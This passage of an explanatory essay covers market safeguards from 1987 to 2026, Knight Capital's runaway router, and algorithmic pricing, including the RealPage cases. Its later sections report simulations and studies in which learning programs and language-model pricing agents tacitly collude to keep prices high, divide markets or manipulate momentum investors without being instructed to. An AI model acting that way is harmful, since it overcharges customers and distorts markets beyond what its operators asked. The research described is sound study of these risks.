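The outcome in 1987 is harder to judge. Trading became orderly again, but the loss of value lasted much longer. The US Congress's audit office notes that the Dow ended 1987 higher than it began, although well below its level in early October (GAO, 1988). Prices had risen so quickly before the crash that the task force doubted whether company fundamentals justified them. A full recovery would therefore have meant a return to prices that may have been too high.

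## Trading halts and other safeguards since 2010

The market-wide circuit breakers in force on 6 May 2010 required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, so the Flash Crash did not trigger them. No rule paused trading in an individual share on every exchange at once. Over the next four years, the SEC and the exchanges added safeguards and tightened existing ones.

### How the safeguards work

The first check happens before an order leaves the broker. Under a rule the SEC adopted in November 2010, brokers with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that reject orders that look mistaken, duplicate earlier ones, or would take the firm or a customer past a set financial limit. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that brokers must also review these controls regularly and that the chief executive must certify them every year.

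Once an order reaches an exchange, price bands limit the prices at which it can trade. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) describes this system, which the exchanges phased in between April 2013 and May 2014. A computer averages a share's trade prices over the previous five minutes to get a reference price, which it updates when the average has moved by at least 1 per cent. At the time, the bands extended 5 per cent either side of the reference price for most large companies and 10 per cent for most smaller ones. They were twice as wide near the start and end of the day.

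Suppose a large company's reference price is $100. Nobody can sell its shares below $95, so a trade at one cent is impossible. If the lowest asking price drops to $95, and the orders at that price aren't all filled or withdrawn within 15 seconds, trading in the shares stops on every exchange for five minutes and restarts with an auction. This limit doesn't prevent a slow decline, because the reference price follows the market down.

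The market-wide circuit breakers date from 1988. In 2013 the exchanges lowered the thresholds from falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow to falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500, measured from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent stops all trading in US shares and share options for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

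Exchanges can still cancel trades that are "clearly erroneous" under their rules, as they did in 2010. The price bands should have made such cancellations rarer, but Moise and Flaherty found no overall reduction compared with an earlier system, which paused trading in a share after its price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. Their data did not show why each trade was cancelled, so this is weak evidence about trades made by mistake. They also found that pauses became less common in large companies' shares and more common in smaller companies' shares. After a pause, prices tended to return to the earlier band, which suggests that many pauses interrupted a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers.

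### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule on brokers' own checks was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the brokerage Knight Capital lost control of its software. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges.

The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter used to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

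From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read such messages, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders with the old code. Without a working counter, it kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

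At the open, Knight's senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to a system that could block orders. The account also held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The router kept trading while the technology team searched for the fault. During the search, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too.

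In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. It unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

The first e-mail arrived an hour and a half before the losses began, but nobody able to act had read it, so the problem went unnoticed. After staff knew something was wrong, they looked for the cause before disconnecting the router. They could have disconnected it without knowing the cause, but the SEC found that Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do so. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after an emergency drill. Knight fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

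The exchanges' safeguards were poorly suited to this fault. The single-stock circuit breakers of the time did not take effect until 9:45, and they responded to sudden price moves, whereas Knight's error was in the number of shares it traded. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

Knight regained control of the router that morning but could not get the money back. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case under the market access rule. By then, Knight's parent company had merged with another trading firm.

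### Halts and fund prices in August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, trading halts added to the market's problems. Investors around the world were selling shares because they feared a sharp slowdown in China, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. In the US, many exchange-traded funds fell much further in price than the shares they held.

Arbitrageurs normally close such gaps, but they need to know what the shares are worth, and that was hard to establish. According to SEC staff findings reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its listed S&P 500 companies by 9:35. The staff also found that, for funds and similar products, the number of shares offered or sought near the current price was more than 90 per cent lower than usual.

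Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these were in just 327 exchange-traded products, while about 80 per cent of such products had none. Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq companies also swung wildly even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

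ICI, the US fund industry's association, argued that the price bands had worked but the reopenings had not. Exchanges reopened funds in different ways, and one of them, NYSE Arca, held an auction but required the new price to be within a set range of the last one. If a fund whose shares were worth $40 stopped trading at $25 and could reopen at most 10 per cent higher, it would reopen at $27.50, buyers would push the price up to its new upper band, and trading would stop again. The 327 affected products averaged about 3.2 halts each, which fits this explanation. The exchanges later changed the reopening procedure.

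The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it relied on out-of-date prices. The S&P 500 index used Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened in New York, so it showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent. A large fund that follows the index fell 7.8 per cent, and its holdings were down 8 per cent at live prices. It is unclear whether a 15-minute halt would have helped, because the fund was back above its opening price by 9:40 and stopping the market might only have delayed the recovery.

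### China's circuit breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before, with a first threshold of 5 per cent. The market reached that threshold on 4 and 7 January, two of the first four trading days, and the authorities abolished the rule. The safeguard itself had not behaved as its designers intended, but they could withdraw it within days because nobody had yet come to depend on it.

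Many traders suspect that a circuit breaker can hasten the fall it is supposed to stop, which they call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect mathematically. Investors cannot sell during a halt, however bad the news gets, so some sell early as the market approaches the threshold. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers willing to risk being stuck. The lower price brings the halt closer and gives other investors a reason to sell, so the fall reinforces itself even if no one panics.

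Chen and colleagues then compared the model with real trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a circuit breaker, volatility rose at an increasing rate, large falls became more likely and trading increased, according to an article from MIT Sloan, where Hui Chen is a professor. These observations match the model, but a market near its threshold has already fallen a lot, and whatever caused that fall could also have made trading more volatile.

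The evidence from China is also suggestive. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the two halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a few stocks that hit their own upper price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the market index came within 3 per cent of triggering a market-wide halt. This evidence covers only two days of halts and a handful of stocks, so it can't settle the question.

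Chen concludes that the threshold should depend on how much a market normally moves, which seems sound even if the magnet effect is small. If a typical daily move is 1 per cent, a fall of 5 per cent is rare, but if it is 2.5 per cent, ordinary bad news can bring the market close to a halt.

### The halts of 2020 and 2026

US exchanges had halted trading across the whole market only once, in 1997, before the COVID-19 pandemic led to four halts in ten days. The times and figures in the table come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges produced with advice from large trading and investment firms.

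| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Background | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | More deaths in Italy, collapse in oil prices | 7.6% down |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Health authorities declare a pandemic | 9.5% down |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | More of the US economy shuts down | 12% down |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Prices fall across several kinds of asset | 5.2% down |

These sell-offs had an identifiable cause, and none was a flash crash. Investors had good reason to value companies less than they had in February, so a pause could give people time to think but could not restore pre-pandemic prices. On three of the four days, the index closed even lower than the level that had triggered the halt.

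The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and seemed to calm the market. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and quoted prices soon became less volatile after each reopening. WFE, an industry body for exchanges, likewise found that selling pressure eased after the halts. It also found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before them, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. Both groups were judging rules that exchanges had helped to write. Chen saw no obvious signs of malfunction as the market approached the thresholds, and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

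Three of the four halts are poor tests of the magnet effect because they came within six minutes of the opening, after S&P 500 futures had already fallen to their overnight limit. On 16 March the market was open for only one second, which left no time for a rush to sell shares ahead of the halt. The 18 March halt is a better test because the fall lasted about two hours, but it is only one case.

The process still depended partly on people. CME staff stopped trading in its futures by hand about a minute after each halt began, once they had heard about the halt on a conference call. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime, and CME cancelled none of them. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that their members had reported after the halts began.

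South Korea has since used its circuit breakers much more often. Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) reports that trading stopped for 20 minutes in both the Kospi and Kosdaq markets on 15 October 2026. On 6 November the exchange stopped Kospi trading for 20 minutes at 9:03 a.m., after the index had fallen more than 8 per cent. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) attributes this to a fall in US technology shares, after midterm election results raised fears of slower data centre construction. It was the tenth halt of the year. The ten halts seem to reflect a very volatile year rather than software faults. By Chen's reasoning, the threshold may also be too tight for that market.

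### AI traders in simulations

The programs involved in the 1987 and 2010 crashes followed rules that people had written. Newer programs can learn their own strategies, and most of the evidence about how groups of them would behave comes from simulations.

Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein, economists at the Wharton School, and their colleagues studied simulated traders that used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn more. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the results. The programs had private information about an asset's value. If they had competed hard, their trades would have quickly moved the price to match that information and used up the profit. Instead, they learned to trade less on what they knew, and all of them earned more than they would have under competition. They did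 this without communicating or agreeing to anything, and prices became less informative as a result.

The simulated traders reached this outcome in two ways. In some markets, each program learned that trading aggressively would provoke the others into doing the same, so it held back. This worked only when prices were not too efficient and the traders' information advantage was not too large. The other way, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", also worked in efficient markets. The programs shared a learning bias that made them too timid, and they all profited because they were all timid. For example, a program might try a large trade, lose money by bad luck and rarely try one again.

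Authorities trying to prevent such behaviour can look for threats and retaliation in trading records, but a shared bias might leave no sign of either. Markets can cope with many foolish traders if their mistakes are independent and cancel out, but programs that learned from similar data may make the same mistake at the same time.

According to more recent Wharton research, informed AI speculators that plan ahead could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall (Knowledge at Wharton, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, 2026). In the simplest version, the speculators buy first, wait for the rising price to attract these investors, and then sell to them. In 1987, portfolio insurers also bought after prices rose and sold after they fell, and some traders sold ahead of them.

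### A model of AI wealth managers selling together

Many small investors could also sell at the same time if AI systems manage their savings. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated this using the daily returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. Each client in the model has an AI agent that forms a view of the market, checks the client's risk every day and trades immediately. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30 per cent halve them after a loss of more than 15 per cent.

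Kohli first asked how many independent opinions such a market would contain. If there are many clients, the effective number is

$$N = \frac{1}{(1-h)\,[\rho + (1-\rho)H]}$$

where $h$ is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances. Of the remaining variation, $\rho$ is the share common to all AI models. $H$ measures concentration and is the sum of the squared market shares of the companies that provide the models. One company had 80.5 per cent of chatbot use in September 2026, which makes $H$ about 0.66. With $h$ = 0.4 and $\rho$ = 0.48, $N$ is about 2, so millions of clients would have the diversity of opinion of two investors. Even if no provider had a significant share, $N$ would rise only to about 3.5.

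In the simulation, market-wide falls came from the agents' risk rules, which made them all sell at once. Their shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another and did not cause crashes. When agents managed 5 per cent of the market, their trading caused a fall of at least 1.4 per cent in about one of every hundred five-day periods. When they managed 15 per cent, falls that occurred equally often were at least about 2.2 per cent.

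The table shows how different safeguards changed the size of these falls, with agents managing 5 per cent of the market.

| Safeguard in Kohli's simulation | Change in the size of severe falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable change |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Capping the agents' daily trading after heavy activity | 35% smaller |
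| Giving agents different risk thresholds | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

When Kohli simulated false information reaching one provider's agents, having more providers did reduce the resulting fall. The fall was more than five times as large when that provider served 80 per cent of clients as when it served 10 per cent.

Kohli also added the agents to past crashes. If the agents had managed 10 per cent of the market in 2020, the fall from peak to trough would have been about 8.6 percentage points deeper. The slower decline of 2008 would have been slightly shallower, because the agents would have sold early and started buying again before prices bottomed out.

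These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and no data yet exist on real trading by language-model agents at scale. The model also leaves out professional traders who might anticipate the selling. They could buy the cheap shares and soften the fall, or sell first and deepen it.

### Warnings from the Bank of England and doubts from traders

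Two Bank of England officials warned about similar risks in 2026. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a conference in Portugal that AI agents trained in similar ways could all react identically to a shock and turn it into a "market meltdown" (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said such agents could collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Neither official reported that AI agents had already caused a crash.

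Professional traders think autonomous agents are a long way off, according to *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). They expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep people in their jobs for a while. Traders know how their firms work, but they also have an interest in believing they are hard to replace.

Even if they are right about their own firms, ordinary investors may be adopting AI faster. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions. Most of them may still approve every trade themselves, but they could all sell at once if similar assistants give them the same advice when the market falls.

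## Pricing algorithms that raised prices without being told to

In 2011, pricing software used by two booksellers on Amazon raised the price of an out-of-print textbook above $23 million. The software had no limits comparable to the stock market's price bands.

### A $23 million book about flies

A researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory in Berkeley, California, wanted a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes working out the pattern in the prices by reloading the page.

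Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and was relying on its good reputation with customers to list the book at a higher price, planning to buy a copy elsewhere if somebody ordered it.

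If bordeebook's price starts at $p_0$, its price after $n$ days is

$$p_n = p_0 \times (0.9983 \times 1.270589)^n \approx p_0 \times 1.268^n$$

The prices grow without limit because the product of the two factors is greater than 1. If it were less than 1, they would shrink towards zero. Profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17 per cent, so any bordeebook markup above about that figure would have sent prices upwards. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller who set prices by hand, since it would have changed the price once and then stopped.

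At this rate the price doubles about every three days and takes about 51 days to rise from $134.97 to the peak of $23,698,655.93. Customers could not slow the increase by refusing to buy, because neither rule seems to have taken sales into account.

The price peaked on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's dropped to $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed, but did not know who. One correction brought down both prices because the other seller's software followed it. The episode counts as recovered, although the prices would have started climbing again unless somebody also changed one of the two pricing rules.

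### How a program learns what to charge

Software that raised the price of every textbook by 10 per cent would be much harder to notice than software that priced one at $23 million, and it could affect many more people. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices, according to a study cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

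The booksellers' software followed fixed rules, but newer programs can develop their own. Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether such programs would learn to charge supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the level that competing sellers would reach without coordination. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less. In each period, the program does the following:

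1. It finds the row that matches the prices all firms charged in the last period.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random.
3. It observes its profit and its rivals' new prices, which determine the next row.
4. It adjusts the estimate for the price it has just tried.

The adjustment in the last step is

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{profit} + \delta \times \text{best estimate in the next row})$$

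Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and $\delta$ is the present value of a unit of profit next period. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.15 and $\delta$ is 0.95. If the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3, and the best estimate in the next row is 6, the program has evidence that the cell is worth 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 = 6. It moves the estimate 15 per cent of the way there, to 5.15.

The procedure contains no instruction to cooperate and no model of the other firm. The program treats a rival's price like any other part of its environment.

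### What two programs did in a simulated market

In the main version of the experiment, two firms sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. As a product's price rose, more of its customers switched to the other product or bought nothing. If each firm had chosen its best price given the other's, both would have charged the competitive price of about 1.47. A single owner of both firms would have charged the monopoly price of about 1.9. The programs could choose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

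The programs began by choosing at random, then did so less and less often. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

where $\pi$ is the average profit per firm after the programs have settled down, $\pi_N$ the profit under competition and $\pi_M$ the profit under monopoly. A gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 100 per cent means perfect collusion. The table gives the results for the main settings and for several changes to the market.

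| Simulated market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three identical firms | 64% |
| Four identical firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with half the other's costs | 76% |
| Two firms, demand varying widely at random | 70% |
| Two firms, 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One firm entering and leaving at random | under 60% |

Calvano and colleagues tested why neither program undercut the other by waiting until prices had settled and then forcing one program to charge less for a single period. In many sessions both programs had settled at 1.78. Whatever the size of the forced cut, the other program responded by lowering its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. The program that had been forced to cut, now free to choose again, charged about the same. Both prices then rose gradually and in most cases returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The cut reduced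 the long-run profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent.

Economists call the period of low prices a punishment, although the programs contain only tables of numbers. The punishment works as a balancing loop that keeps prices too high, since any move towards competition sets off a reaction that restores the high price. Unlike the book's price, which kept rising until somebody noticed, these prices settle at a level that may look normal to customers.

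### Did the programs really collude?

The programs learned slowly. At a middle setting, they needed an average of 850,000 periods before their strategies stopped changing. If a period lasted five minutes, that would take about eight years, longer than any sensible firm would let its software experiment on customers.

Calvano and colleagues replied that profits began to rise long before the programs finished learning, and that firms could train their software in a simulation first. To test how well such training would carry over, they gave trained programs new partners and turned off random exploration. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, which suggests that each program had learned to coordinate only with its original partner. The gain then rose again, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the original time. By the same arithmetic, that would take under ten months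 instead of eight years, which is still slow but no longer implausible.

The results might also depend on how the programs explore. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, and the profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent in all of them. But random exploration always faded, and the programs settled only when it had nearly stopped. A real firm whose costs and customers keep changing may need to go on testing new prices, which would make it harder for its rivals' software to settle. Both simulated firms also used the same kind of program, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that coordination might be harder between different kinds.

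A more basic doubt is whether this is collusion. Economists use the word only when firms keep prices high because rivals would respond to a price cut in a way that made it unprofitable. In a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learning programs also kept prices above the competitive level, but the effect was larger when the programs had no memory and were set to maximize only immediate profit. Such programs cannot punish a rival for cutting its price, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

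The programs in the 2020 experiment priced almost competitively when they had no memory. When they placed little value on future profits, the gain fell to 16 per cent, and the limited choice of prices could explain most of that. In about half of the sessions at the main settings, each program had found the best possible reply to the other, and on average the programs lost only about 0.2 per cent through imperfect replies. More than 95 per cent of forced price cuts were unprofitable.

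Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov remain sceptical in *Collusion by mistake* (2024). They found that more thorough exploration made such programs compete harder, and that more sophisticated programs could exploit the ones that seemed to collude. In the 2020 experiment, however, extensive exploration tended to go with larger profits, up to a point. The results probably differ because the markets and settings were different. The evidence seems to show that Q-learning programs can learn real punishment strategies, but not that they usually will.

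Customers pay too much whether high prices come from poor learning or from a profitable strategy, but the remedy may differ. Firms have a reason to replace software that learns poorly, which would bring prices down, but better software will preserve high prices that come from a profitable strategy. The simulated share traders described earlier reached high profits in both ways.

### Language models that set prices

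Language models avoid slow learning because their developers have already trained them on huge amounts of text. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that a firm can use one without expensive training for its own market and can instruct it in ordinary language.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had large language models set prices in simulated markets with a few competing firms. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small, seemingly innocent differences in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high prices went. The models' behaviour and written reasoning suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because of the risk of a price war.

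The wording of an instruction can raise prices without any malice from the manager who wrote it. A manager who asks a model to focus on long-run profit, an ordinary instruction, might end up with higher prices than one who mentions sales volume. Neither has made an agreement with a competitor or thought about collusion.

Models can also avoid competing by selling different things. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested them in a market where firms choose how much of several products to supply and the market sets the prices. The models divided up the market without being told to. This could be harder to detect than matching high prices, because a firm can have many good reasons to specialise.

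All of these experiments used simplified markets, where the models faced few rivals and nobody had an interest in breaking up the arrangement. But people are already working on commercial versions. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a system that uses a language model to price products in online shops, and a blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents with Anthropic's model Claude.

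### German petrol stations after 2017

The best field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Petrol suits this kind of study because it is much the same everywhere and researchers can calculate the margin by subtracting the wholesale price from the pump price.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices, such as how often it changed them and how fast it responded to rivals. About 30 per cent of stations had such changes in more than one measure within a four-week period. Most of these changes came in the middle of 2017, around when the software became widely available, which suggests that the method was detecting real adoptions.

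Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, since a station might buy software because it is already well run or because conditions in its town are changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. Headquarters chooses software for many stations at once, so its decision is less likely to depend on conditions in one town.

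The 2020 version of the paper by Assad and colleagues gives the size of the effects:

| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Stations without a local competitor | No increase |
| Stations with local competitors | 9% higher |
| Two-station markets, one station adopts | No change |
| Two-station markets, both adopt | 28% higher |

The increase appeared only at stations with competitors, and in two-station markets only when both stations had pricing software. This is hard to explain if the software was only better at judging what customers would pay, because stations without competitors should then have gained too.

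Margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. This is reasonable, because a fixed rule such as "match the rival's price" should have had an effect almost at once. But managers may also have needed time to trust the software, and nobody outside the firms knows exactly how it worked. The stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier, which could have coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss this arrangement in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

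Drivers had little chance of noticing. Suppose petrol costs €1.40 a litre and the station's margin is 8 cents. A 28 per cent increase in the margin adds about 2.2 cents a litre, or 90 cents on a 40-litre tank, which is easy to miss among normal price changes. Economists needed detailed price records to find the effect, and the 2020 paper appeared about three years after the software arrived. The paper showed a pattern across many stations but did not identify a firm that any agency could prosecute.

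### Why cartel law has trouble with learned prices

Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements to fix prices rather than high prices themselves, because a firm is normally free to watch its competitors' prices and respond to them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, follows this approach. If two managers meet in a hotel and fix their prices, investigators can look for witnesses, messages and receipts. But Calvano and colleagues write that two learning programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action".

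The law's tolerance of high prices reached without an agreement made sense when people set prices. In experiments, two human sellers often kept prices high without communicating, but three rarely did and four almost never did, although sellers in some later experiments succeeded more often. Legal action against firms that had no agreement would therefore have caught few real offenders and risked punishing innocent firms. The simulated programs still achieved more than half of the possible profit gain with four firms, so the law's tolerance may no longer make sense.

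It is also unclear what a court should order. A court can tell managers to stop meeting, but it can hardly tell a firm to ignore its competitors' prices, because firms also need that information to compete.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's software and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. This seems promising, but in their own experiment, trained programs lost most of their profit gain when paired with an unfamiliar partner. An agency that tested one firm's program alone might therefore find that it competed quite well. The agency would probably need the software of every firm in the market and the data each program had learned from.

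### RealPage and rents

The best-known legal case about pricing software is much easier for the law to handle because the competitors were sharing information. The Texas company RealPage sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations for empty apartments, which they do not have to follow (Fortune, 2025). The US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on confidential data from competing landlords, that some of its features limited price cuts, and that RealPage held meetings where rival property managers exchanged sensitive information.

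In a court filing about the landlord Willow Bridge, the Justice Department (2026) explained why it considered landlords' use of RealPage's software an agreement. Competing landlords had licensed the software and supplied it with their private data, and according to the department, they understood that this was likely to align their prices. The landlords did not have to speak to each other, because each had a contract with RealPage.

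If this account is right, RealPage's software did roughly what its makers and customers wanted, so the case is closer to harm knowingly accepted for profit than to a loss of control. The company denies wrongdoing. It says its use of private data has led to lower rents, because tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025).

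The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' non-public data to calculate rents. The company may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

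A separate settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge, which the government filed in July 2026, is stricter in some ways. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) bars the landlord's own software from using other companies' non-public data, even for training. It also bars Willow Bridge from using outside software that rewards it for accepting recommended rents. The landlord may still use RealPage products that comply with RealPage's settlement.

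Tenants began suing in late 2022. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that their lawsuits named RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. On 15 October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth almost $360 million with many landlords and property managers. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants deny wrongdoing. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court did not decide who was right.

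Several states are still pursuing cases. In July 2026 a judge allowed the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C. to seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. They cannot seek compensation for residents, because the private settlements had already resolved those claims (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). RealPage has argued in the North Carolina court that its federal settlement leaves nothing for the states to sue over, and a group of states has asked the court to reject that argument.

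### New state laws

Legislators have tried to make such cases easier to bring. California's governor signed a law on 6 October 2025 and New York enacted one ten days later, according to Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that Connecticut has since passed one too, with penalties of up to $100,000 for a person and $1 million for a company. MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws* adds Washington state to the list.

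| State | What the law restricts |
|---|---|
| California | Anticompetitive agreements to use shared pricing algorithms, in any industry |
| New York | Setting rents on the advice of software that coordinates between landlords |
| Connecticut | "Revenue management devices" for setting rents |
| Washington | Landlords' use of pricing tools that rely on non-public data |

New York's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, applies to landlords who use such software "knowingly or with reckless disregard" (Foley & Lardner, 2025), so prosecutors need not prove that landlords ever talked to one another. At least seven cities have also passed bans, including Philadelphia, San Francisco and Minneapolis. Seattle fines landlords $7,500 each time they use such a service to help set a rent (Shelterforce, 2025). RealPage has been fighting the state bans.

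Other new laws, such as those in Maryland and New Jersey, concern personalised pricing, where a shop uses a customer's own data to set that customer's price. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, distinguishes these from the laws about competitors' data. Personalised pricing can be unfair to customers, but it does not require two firms to coordinate.

Most of these legal rules cover shared software or shared data, and would probably not apply to two firms that each built their own program to track the other's advertised prices. The RealPage and Willow Bridge settlements also let landlords use public data, including competitors' asking rents. The programs in the 2020 experiment used only past prices. Landlords could therefore comply with the settlements and still have software that learned not to undercut competitors.

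### Recovery without a known competitive price

The booksellers' episode ended when the textbook's price returned to a recognisably normal level. For petrol and rent, nobody can look up the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues could calculate one for their market because they had invented its customers and costs. In Germany, economists had to estimate it by comparing petrol stations, and their result depends on whether they correctly identified which stations used pricing software.

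The effect on rents is harder still to judge, because apartments differ and so many landlords used the same software. If rents in a city fall after RealPage changes its product, the settlement may have restored competition, or employers may have left the city. If rents rise, they might have risen faster under the old software. A court can check that RealPage has stopped using recent private data, and so that the authorities have regained control of one practice, but it can't tell from that whether rents have returned to the level competition would have set.

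If a million renters shared the $360 million settlement equally, each would get about $360 before legal costs. That equals a 2 per cent overcharge for one year on a rent of $1,500 a month, but the settlement covers a little over seven years. The number of claimants may be very different, and nobody has established whether renters were overcharged, or by how much. Renters must file a claim by 29 January 2027, but many former tenants have moved since 2018 and may never do so.

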